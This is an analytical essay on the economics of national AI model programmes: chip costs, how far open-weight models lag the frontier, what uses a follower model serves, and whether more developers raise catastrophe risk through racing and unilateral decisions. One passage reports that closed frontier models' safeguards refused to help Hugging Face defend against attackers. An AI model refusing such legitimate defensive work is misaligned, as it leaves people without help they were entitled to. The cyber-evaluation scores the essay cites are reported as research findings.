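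The smaller estimates, for rental, power and agents, look low. Leicht based his rental figure partly on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic was paying for xAI's Colossus cluster. At that rate, $25 billion would last 20 months. By October, Anthropic's agreement with the same company, now called SpaceXAI, came to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That larger payment probably buys more chips, but $25 billion would cover only eight months of it.

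The $3 billion for electricity would pay to run the finished data centres for one year, at around $60 per megawatt-hour. That may be enough if most of the chips arrive late in the four years, but not if all of them run for two years.

A new developer's main difficulty with foreign AI agents is getting access to them at all, whatever the price. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models, and other companies could do the same. Without good agents, the developer's research would be slower from the start.

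### Checking the price of the chips

Chips and data centres make up more than half of Leicht's total. He allows $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the building, cooling and network. According to Tully, chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. At that ratio, about $73,000 to $80,000 of Leicht's figure would pay for equipment and the rest for the building.

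Rental prices suggest that Leicht's figure for buying and housing a chip is not too high. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell-generation chips, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh, 2026). That comes to about $98,000 per chip per year, as much as Leicht would pay to buy a chip and house it. Google's rate is roughly twice the short-term market price, but at Nebius's list price of $8.50 an hour for a B200, a customer would still spend Leicht's purchase price in about 15 months.

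Rents are high partly because of a shortage, so they don't show exactly what the chips cost to buy. But they are high enough that a programme needing millions of chips for several years should buy them if it can. Anthropic, which has mostly rented so far, is starting to buy some chips.

South Korea has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, or about $287,000 each, which is higher than Leicht's price. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and the budget may also cover servers, networks or other costs. The two prices are equivalent if one Vera Rubin chip does the work of about three Blackwell chips. If it does less, Leicht's estimate is too low for a buyer like South Korea.

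A more serious problem is that the number of chips may already be out of date. Leicht assumed the project would need about as much computing as one major American laboratory had scheduled in June. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has since signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, and estimates that the company's five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Leicht's plan allows about $80 billion a year for chips, data centres and interim rental.

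Leicht argues that his project could manage with less computing because it would have fewer users to serve. Serving fewer users would reduce Anthropic's computing by at most about a third, because most of it goes to research and internal use. The reduction would be larger at OpenAI, which Epoch AI says divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

OpenAI's computing drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would end the year at 5.7 gigawatts. Leicht's project would take four years to reach that size.

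$300 billion is a reasonable price for 3 million chips, but that many may not be enough to match a leading American company in 2030.

### National clusters and company clusters

A B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The table assumes that each cluster spends 90 days on one training run at 35 percent of that speed. The 35 percent figure is optimistic, since SK Telecom's B200s averaged about 23 percent while training A.X K2.

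| Chips | Who has or plans about this many | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | Each remaining team in South Korea's contest | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3,800 Grace Blackwells, counted as B200s | Mistral, for Large 4 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 B200s | Sarvam, which plans to use Blackwell chips | 6 × 10^25 |
| 82,000 B200s | The number needed to match Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

A Korean team would need about 20 years to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4, and Sarvam's planned cluster would need two years. Grok 4 is also an old model by now. The leading companies haven't disclosed how much computation they used to train their closed 2026 models, and nobody has published an estimate.

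The larger programmes come closer to the computation used to train Grok 4. If a Vera Rubin chip is as fast as three B200s, the 10,000 in South Korea's frontier programme could supply about a third of that computation in 90 days. Japan's Noetra, with about 27,500 Rubin chips, could barely match it in the same time. But Noetra's data centre opens in June 2028, three years after Grok 4 came out.

The European Union has the most ambitious public plan outside the United States and China. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected it to have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If the chips were as fast as B200s, a single site could train a model of Grok 4's size in under 90 days. They valued the EU's commitments to AI computing at over €20 billion, but said that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more.

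Those comparisons assume that each national programme uses its whole cluster for one training run. A working laboratory also needs chips for experiments, and the leading American companies have far more chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though each figure could be off by a quarter or more. By peak speed, 10,000 B200s equal about 23,000 H100s, a little over 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity at that time.

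South Korea's frontier programme has a budget of about $3.5 billion, which would pay for roughly a month of Anthropic's computing at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. Private investors are supposed to match that money, which would be enough for a second month. Japan's five-year budget of 1 trillion yen would also cover about two months.

The companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest American cloud and internet companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, they would spend South Korea's whole frontier budget in less than two days. Only part of this money goes to frontier AI, because they also run ordinary cloud services and rent chips to thousands of customers. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used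 less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

National programmes also have to keep buying chips to maintain their position. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a cluster that is large when a parliament approves it may be ordinary by the time it opens.

### Why a good model may cost much less

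Capability doesn't depend on spending alone, and some developers have done well with very little money. Motif Technologies used a share of the budget for South Korea's contest to build a model that ranked tenth in the world. Z.ai's yearly research computing bill was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in the first part of 2026.

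The cost of reaching a given capability falls for two main reasons. The first is algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same capability from less computation. They find model designs that learn more from each token, choose better training text and write software that keeps chips busy. The second is faster chips, which cut the cost of SK Telecom's A.X K2.

The other reason is that copying costs less than discovering. A leading laboratory pays for many experiments that fail. A follower can read the published research, hire people who know what worked, or learn that something is possible and focus on that. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the original cost went to exploration, a competitor could repeat the result for a fraction of the total.

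They also looked for signs of this in the accounts, since a company that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research computing on final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was about the same. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the comparison is weak evidence either way. The low totals at both Chinese companies are better evidence that followers can save money.

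Some of those savings depend on another developer having paid to build a better model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. A government that expects to build a good model cheaply should ask how much of the savings depends on access to such a model, because that access could end.

A small budget makes sense for a country aiming at a fixed level of capability. Suppose better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching a given capability by two-thirds every year. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to develop today would then cost about $330 million next year and $110 million the year after. A country that wants a model as good as today's best, for translating documents or answering questions about benefits, can wait and pay much less. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in under a year, so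 the country may not have to pay for training at all.

The same argument doesn't apply to matching the leaders, because they use the better methods too. When training becomes three times as efficient, a leading company can get three times as much out of the same budget, and its budget is also growing. A follower whose spending stays flat will keep producing better models but fall further behind, unless copying also gets easier.

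South Korea's contest confused building a useful national model with keeping up with the frontier. Its budget paid for a useful Korean model. But its target was 95 percent of the leaders' performance, which rises with every new release from OpenAI or Anthropic. The contestants' models could therefore improve during 2026 while the gap, according to the science ministry, widened.

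## What a model behind the frontier is worth

A country that builds a model below the frontier gets roughly what American companies were selling some months earlier. To estimate how many months, researchers take the model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached that score. Most estimates are for open-weight models, because anyone can test them, and the best of these are Chinese. Few programmes elsewhere do as well, so the estimated lags are close to the shortest a new national developer can hope for.

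### How long the lag is

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these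 results.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about two months behind the leading models by DeepSeek's own figures, five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, and eight months behind according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested it in five fields.

DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

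Independent researchers see the same pattern, which matters because an American agency might like to find American models ahead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may look shorter on public tests because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The private figure could be somewhat too high because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

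Two later estimates also differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December. That lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

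| Estimate | Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models | Public / private | 4–6 / 8–10 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6–7 months |
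| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

A well-funded company can train a very large model and still be months behind the frontier. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. It has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and Raschka found that it was 175 days behind.

Forecasts of the lag deserve caution too. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

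### Why index points are not months

South Korea's science ministry reports the country's gap with the frontier in points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In January the best Korean model scored 32 and GPT-5.2 scored 51, as 이 (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim. In August the scores were 47 for Motif 3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. The ministry concluded that the gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16.

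That conclusion doesn't follow, because the index changed in between. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of its tests with harder versions, dropped a fourth and changed the weights. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on the old version. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses data collected from the index, shows that the first closed model to reach 51 on the new version was GPT-5.4, released three months after GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 must therefore score below 51 on the new version.

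Artificial Analysis changed the tests again in September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores 47. Motif 3 also scored 47, but on the version in use in August, so the matching scores don't show that the models are equal.

Even within one version, points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until a new one scores 156. A follower that reaches 151 soon after that release is five points behind, but its lag is short because closed models passed 151 only on the day of the release. The rate also varies in Raschka's figures, which use a separate index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points below the best closed model and 93 days behind, while Ergo was 45 points below and 177 days behind.

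The data from yaroslavvb allow a rough estimate of Korea's lag in months. If closed models reached 51 in March, they had reached 47, the score of Korea's best model, by then at the latest. By that measure, the Korean model was at least five months behind closed models when the ministry announced its results on 18 August.

Expressing the lag in months can also make a large difference in performance sound small. CAISI rates models on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. An agent that has to get twenty such steps right in a row would almost never finish with V4 Pro and would finish about a quarter of the time with GPT-5.5.

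A government should also check what an index tests. The Intelligence Index tests models mainly on English text, and Artificial Analysis measures performance in other languages separately, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a model reads, for example, Korean hospital letters.

### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht argues that a follower is a poor investment for a state whatever the United States does:

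1. Either the US government will keep the most important AI capabilities from other countries, or it will not.
2. If it does, a follower's model is too weak to replace what they have lost.
3. If it does not, importing American models is cheaper than building one.
4. So a follower is not worth its cost in either case.

Leicht's argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. A hospital still wants a small generator during a blackout, even though the generator cannot replace the power grid. To reach his conclusion, Leicht needs the stronger premise that, during a cut-off, a national follower model would be hardly better than whatever else the country could use.

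Free open-weight models often make that stronger premise true. When the US order took Fable 5 offline in June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, so a national model behind the frontier would have added value only if it were better than GLM-5.2.

Leicht concedes that models behind the frontier slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position, provide secure access for tasks that do not need a frontier model, and let their owners train on data they want to keep private. These uses fall between his two scenarios, as does a short or partial cut-off. He would encourage the companies that build such models through ordinary economic policy and objects only to a large state project.

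**Short and partial cut-offs.** A model several months old is usually enough to cover a few weeks without access to a newer one. A seller may also refuse particular requests while serving everyone else. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts open models, it asked closed frontier models for help and their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Hugging Face defended itself with Z.ai's GLM instead, a weaker model that was more useful that day because it would answer.

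**Secret data.** Leicht's third premise fails for an intelligence agency that cannot send its files to any outside company, because the agency cannot use an imported service at any price. But a downloaded model would serve the agency as well as a national one, unless the agency distrusts foreign weights.

Some tasks do not need a frontier model. The research firm RedMonk argues that a model should be judged by whether it is good enough to be useful, @IT reports. RedMonk uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough threshold, and thinks open-weight models passed it between April and July 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If a task has a fixed standard, such as sorting applications by subject, a model that meets the standard remains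 just as useful for that task when it falls further behind the frontier.

**Bargaining over price.** A follower can force the leaders to charge less. In AISI's tests, a task that both models always solved cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The saving is less certain against small American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. These competitors already exist, so another national model would lower prices only if it were better or cheaper.

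In all four cases a country benefits from having a follower's model, but it rarely matters which follower made it. A national model becomes valuable if good foreign weights stop being available, which could happen. Meta has moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model, according to @IT. In July the White House suggested that it might stop American companies from using Chinese models. If there were no successor to download and the frontier kept moving, a model four months behind today would be sixteen months behind in a year.

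A country can prepare for an end to open-weight releases without training a trillion-parameter model. It can keep copies of the best open weights and a team that has trained smaller models from scratch, and spend the rest of the money on a large model if releases stop. The drawback is delay, since the country would then have to order chips, and a first model takes longer than a later one.

### If the best models stop being public

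Leicht also expects followers to fall further behind as American developers keep their best models to themselves. Followers could no longer distil those models or study how they behave. The developers would use them internally to speed up research, and a follower with weaker coding agents would lose ground with each generation.

Some evidence from 2026 fits this account. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling as a result. It gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so hidden models would explain only part of any slowdown.

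The gap is also wide in hacking, where American companies limit access most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated company network as AISI's earlier tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tests, while the best American models did so in about 20. This fits Leicht's account but doesn't prove it, because AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that April, and a follower needs time to respond to a jump even when it can study the new model.

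Raschka's figure of 93 days shows no sign of a collapse in general ability. But he counts only publicly available models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Leicht's prediction is about the gap to those private models, which outsiders cannot measure.

If Leicht is right, free open-weight models will also fall further behind the frontier, because their developers are followers too. His claim therefore weakens the case for relying on open weights as well as the case for building a national model behind the frontier. Governments would be left with deals for access to frontier models or a frontier project, which he doubts they will ever fund.

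### What a health ministry should choose

A health ministry might want AI to summarise 20 million confidential medical letters a year. If each letter is 5,000 tokens long and each summary 500, the model would read 100 billion tokens a year and write 10 billion.

Buying access to GPT-5.4 mini for this work would cost $120,000 a year at the prices CAISI lists ($0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written). DeepSeek's own service would cost about $209,000 because it charges more for reading. Both figures would rise if the model reasoned at length before writing. The letters would leave the ministry's network, and the seller could change or withdraw the model. A private copy from a vendor would keep the letters on the network, but the ministry would still depend on the vendor's terms.

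**Hosting open weights.** Two servers with eight H200 chips each cost about $760,000 a year at Nebius's price. One server running a model like Mistral's Large 4 at a tenth of the chips' rated speed would finish the year's letters in about five months. The second would cover busy hours and breakdowns. The ministry would pay $640,000 a year more than it would for the API, in return for confidentiality and a model that nobody can switch off. It could lower the cost per letter by using the servers for other work at night.

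**Adapting open weights.** The ministry could train the model further on medical text in its own language. Training 49 billion active parameters on 50 billion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about 7,900 B200-hours at the speed SK Telecom achieved, or $67,000 at Nebius's price. Staff and data preparation would cost far more than the chips. A model can memorise its training data, so if the ministry used real patient letters, it would have to guard the weights as closely as the letters.

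Often the ministry won't need to retrain the model. It can store its files in a database and have software pass the relevant ones to the model with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Lu and colleagues describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses a version of this method to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. The agency doesn't have to train the model on the cases, and it can correct a file without changing the model.

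If the ministry trained a model the size of Large 4 from scratch, renting chips for the final run alone would cost at least 20 times as much as a year of hosting. The ministry would control all the training text, but its records would be no safer than with hosted open weights, and its summaries would probably be worse.

| Option | Chips or tokens | Control | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | $120,000 a year | Seller handles the letters and can withdraw the model | Small model in this example; frontier models cost more |
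| Host open weights | $760,000 a year | Letters stay inside; the copy is permanent | Some months behind the frontier |
| Adapt open weights | Hosting plus about $67,000 per round | Same, plus control of the changes | Same in general, possibly better on local medical text |
| Train from scratch | Hosting plus at least $16–66 million | Same, plus choice of all training text | Probably below the best open weights |

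For this ministry, hosting a model is the sensible starting point. It could then adapt the model if tests on a sample of its own letters show a need, and buy frontier access for work that involves no patient data, such as drafting public advice. Lu and colleagues expect most governments to combine options like this, and recommend having more than one supplier for models, chips and energy.

A national model would give the ministry one more set of weights it could host. If it summarised Korean or Hindi letters better than the adapted foreign models, the ministry should use it. The gain to the ministry alone could not cover the cost of training the model, so the developer needs many other customers.

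### Who would pay

Companies behind the frontier have earned little so far. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, less than half of what it spent on research computing over roughly a year. Anthropic took in about $105 million every 28 hours in the first half of 2026. Mistral is privately held and, unlike Z.ai and Anthropic, has not had to publish a prospectus. Investors are willing to fund it, but that is weaker evidence about its sales than accounts would be.

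Selling tokens is a hard way to recover the cost of training. Suppose Sarvam's trillion-parameter model costs $175 million, the middle of its estimate. If Sarvam charged DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens and kept half after paying for chips, it would need to sell about 100 trillion output tokens, or roughly 200 a day for every person in India for a year. Charging for input tokens as well would lower that total, but Sarvam would have to replace the model within a year or so to stay competitive, which limits the time it has to sell them.

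**Public procurement** gives a developer its most dependable income, and South Korea's planned chatbot service may provide this for the teams that supply it. But a ministry that buys a worse model to support a national company is giving that company a subsidy, partly by accepting worse public services. Leicht would also push private firms to use the national model, but only if it reached the frontier. Otherwise, he says, companies would have to work with inferior tools.

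Regulated industries such as banks and hospitals will pay to keep data at home. Much of that money goes to the companies that run the servers and adapt the software, which they can do with someone else's model weights. IBM, for example, uses its Granite models to sell consulting and software, according to @IT. A national developer can do the same, but its income then depends more on its service than on the size of its model.

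**Exports** could go to customers who trust neither American nor Chinese suppliers. Such customers exist, but many businesses seem more interested in performance and price. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens companies used through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose it partly to shop around, so the share across all businesses is probably lower.

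**Equity stakes** like those Canada and South Korea have chosen pay off only if the developer succeeds. Leicht compares such a stake in a frontier developer to a volatile sovereign wealth fund with all its money in one company. A follower's shares are a riskier bet because competitors give similar models away. Nvidia can afford to do this because its models help sell chips, and Alibaba because its models attract cloud customers, while China backs its developers through a state fund of about $8 billion. A follower without another business or a government behind it has to make money from the model itself.

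## Whether more developers make AI more dangerous

A national model can be a poor investment for the country that builds it and still affect everyone else. Critics of such programmes often say that more developers mean more danger. That claim combines three arguments:

1. Developers that compete to be first will cut corners on safety.
2. Each developer might do something harmful, so more developers mean more chances that one of them will.
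3. A leader that wants to slow down can't do so for long if rivals are close behind.

Nearly all national developers are well behind the frontier, and how much that matters differs from one argument to the next.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the much-cited mathematical version of the racing argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

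The maximum, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a stronger one by skimping on safety. The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so the teams don't care who wins when e = 0 and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

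Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(e × n). If the formula gives 1 or more, every team is completely safe. Below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety.

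Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5. The values are examples, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases but not for forecasting.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
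| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The researchers were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

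Economists have since reached similar results with other methods. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss, because a disaster would harm them even if they dropped out.

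Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the argument. Each laboratory keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Adding a competitor strengthens the incentive to hurry, because each laboratory then bears a smaller share of the danger and has another rival to take business from. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. A common speed limit on three laboratories would reduce it to 6 percent. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the rest of the model to it.

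In the main version of his model, Gan holds the total danger fixed and divides it among the laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, each may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, which cover up to five laboratories.

### Does a distant follower count?

In the race model, every new team has the same chance of winning as the others. Gan likewise assumes that each new laboratory has as much computing power as the existing ones. These assumptions describe national programmes poorly, because a team in South Korea's contest would need about 20 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

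In the race model, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, whether there are two teams or twenty. More teams raise the danger only by making a close second place more likely. Sarvam or Noetra would therefore change the leader's behaviour only if it might come second, and for now the leading American companies are mostly racing each other.

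Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a compatible result in a model of two firms that decide when to stop developing. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's technology, but a stronger rival gives the leader more reason to continue. A firm with no serious rival stops earliest. A leader whose rivals are far behind should behave more like that firm than like one with an equally strong rival.

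Still, even a distant follower may push the leaders to hurry. In Gan's model, arriving a year earlier multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize by only 2.5. By that formula, a fourth laboratory that arrived a year after three level rivals would win 12 percent of the time. If customers are that willing to wait, the leaders have a reason to hurry. But Gan chose the 2.5 figure to make the laboratories in his model race at the speed he had assumed, and did not measure it in a market.

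Followers may also take more risks themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a simplified AI race game, players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also reacted to their opponents' latest moves. Players in a game risk much less than a laboratory does, so this is suggestive at best.

The danger from a reckless follower depends on how capable its model is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research steadily raises the level of capability that developers can handle safely. In the equilibrium where firms hold back, the follower races while the leader pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Racing is harmless as long as the follower's model stays below the safe level. If the leaders are already above that level,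 a follower can pass it too a few months later.

A national developer could even make AI less dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can make the race safer in some circumstances, and their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), says Switzerland is advancing a similar model. South Korea's ministry gave some credit for risk management in its contest, but the contest's performance target rewards speed. A developer's caution can change what its rivals do only if the developer has a realistic chance of winning.

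### Many independent decisions

Having more developers could be dangerous even if none of them were racing. Suppose several developers could each release a model that helps users design viruses, and releasing it would do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for the world, but each makes its own estimate of the benefits and harms, and some estimates are too optimistic. The release happens if just one developer's estimate is optimistic enough to favor it.

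When many well-meaning people can each take an action alone, someone takes it more often than is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

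If each of n developers has a chance p of doing something harmful, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5 percent, three developers give 14 percent and ten give 40 percent. The result depends heavily on who counts as a developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth, in 37 countries. With the same p, the formula gives 98 percent for these programmes, which is far too high because most of them could not have built anything dangerous.

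The table drops the assumptions of equal danger and independence in turn. All of the probabilities are invented.

| Developers | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| Three at 5% | 14% |
| Ten at 5%, independent | 40% |
| Ten at 5%, with a 3% chance of a flaw that affects all of them | 21% |
| Three at 5% and seven followers at 0.5% | 17% |
| Three at 5% and seven followers at 10% | 59% |

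We can learn little about the risk from the number of national developers until we know how capable their models are and how well they guard them. The seven followers add only three percentage points to the risk if their models are too weak to do much harm, but they cause most of the total risk if they are careless and their models are strong enough. Both capability and safeguards can change, and the followers' models keep improving.

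**Independence.** Developers often make the same mistakes because they share methods, training data and software. Many national projects start from another company's weights, and developers that distil the same model may copy the same faults. Because failures tend to happen together, the chance that at least one developer fails is lower. But in the third row, all ten developers have a 3 percent chance of failing at once, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent.

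Developers are also more likely to race to release too early when their technologies are alike, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). But the paper finds that competition does not always make firms move faster, because they sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should give weight to what the others think. But the formula also applies to good acts. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of publishing a valuable safety method, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one does. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Z.ai's release of GLM, which Hugging Face used to defend itself, is one small example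 of a useful independent decision.

### How long a leader can pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), replaced that promise with a commitment to delay a "highly capable" model until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. A model is highly capable if it could compress roughly two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

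The framework also covers a close race between careful companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so.

Each additional developer at the frontier makes both commitments less likely to apply, because Anthropic has one more company to stay ahead of or one more whose safeguards it has to check. A developer that is years from a highly capable model does not affect either commitment.

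Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Neither the framework's introduction nor its appendix on competitors names a rival.

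A lead also lasts longer than its length in months suggests, because followers learn from leaders. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and stops. A follower that continues at full speed catches up in six months. If half of the follower's progress had come from the leader's models and methods, it would need twelve.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. It concludes that the United States could limit its companies' computing power or their use of AI in research and probably still keep some of its lead. This reasoning should apply even more to national programmes that start from other developers' weights.

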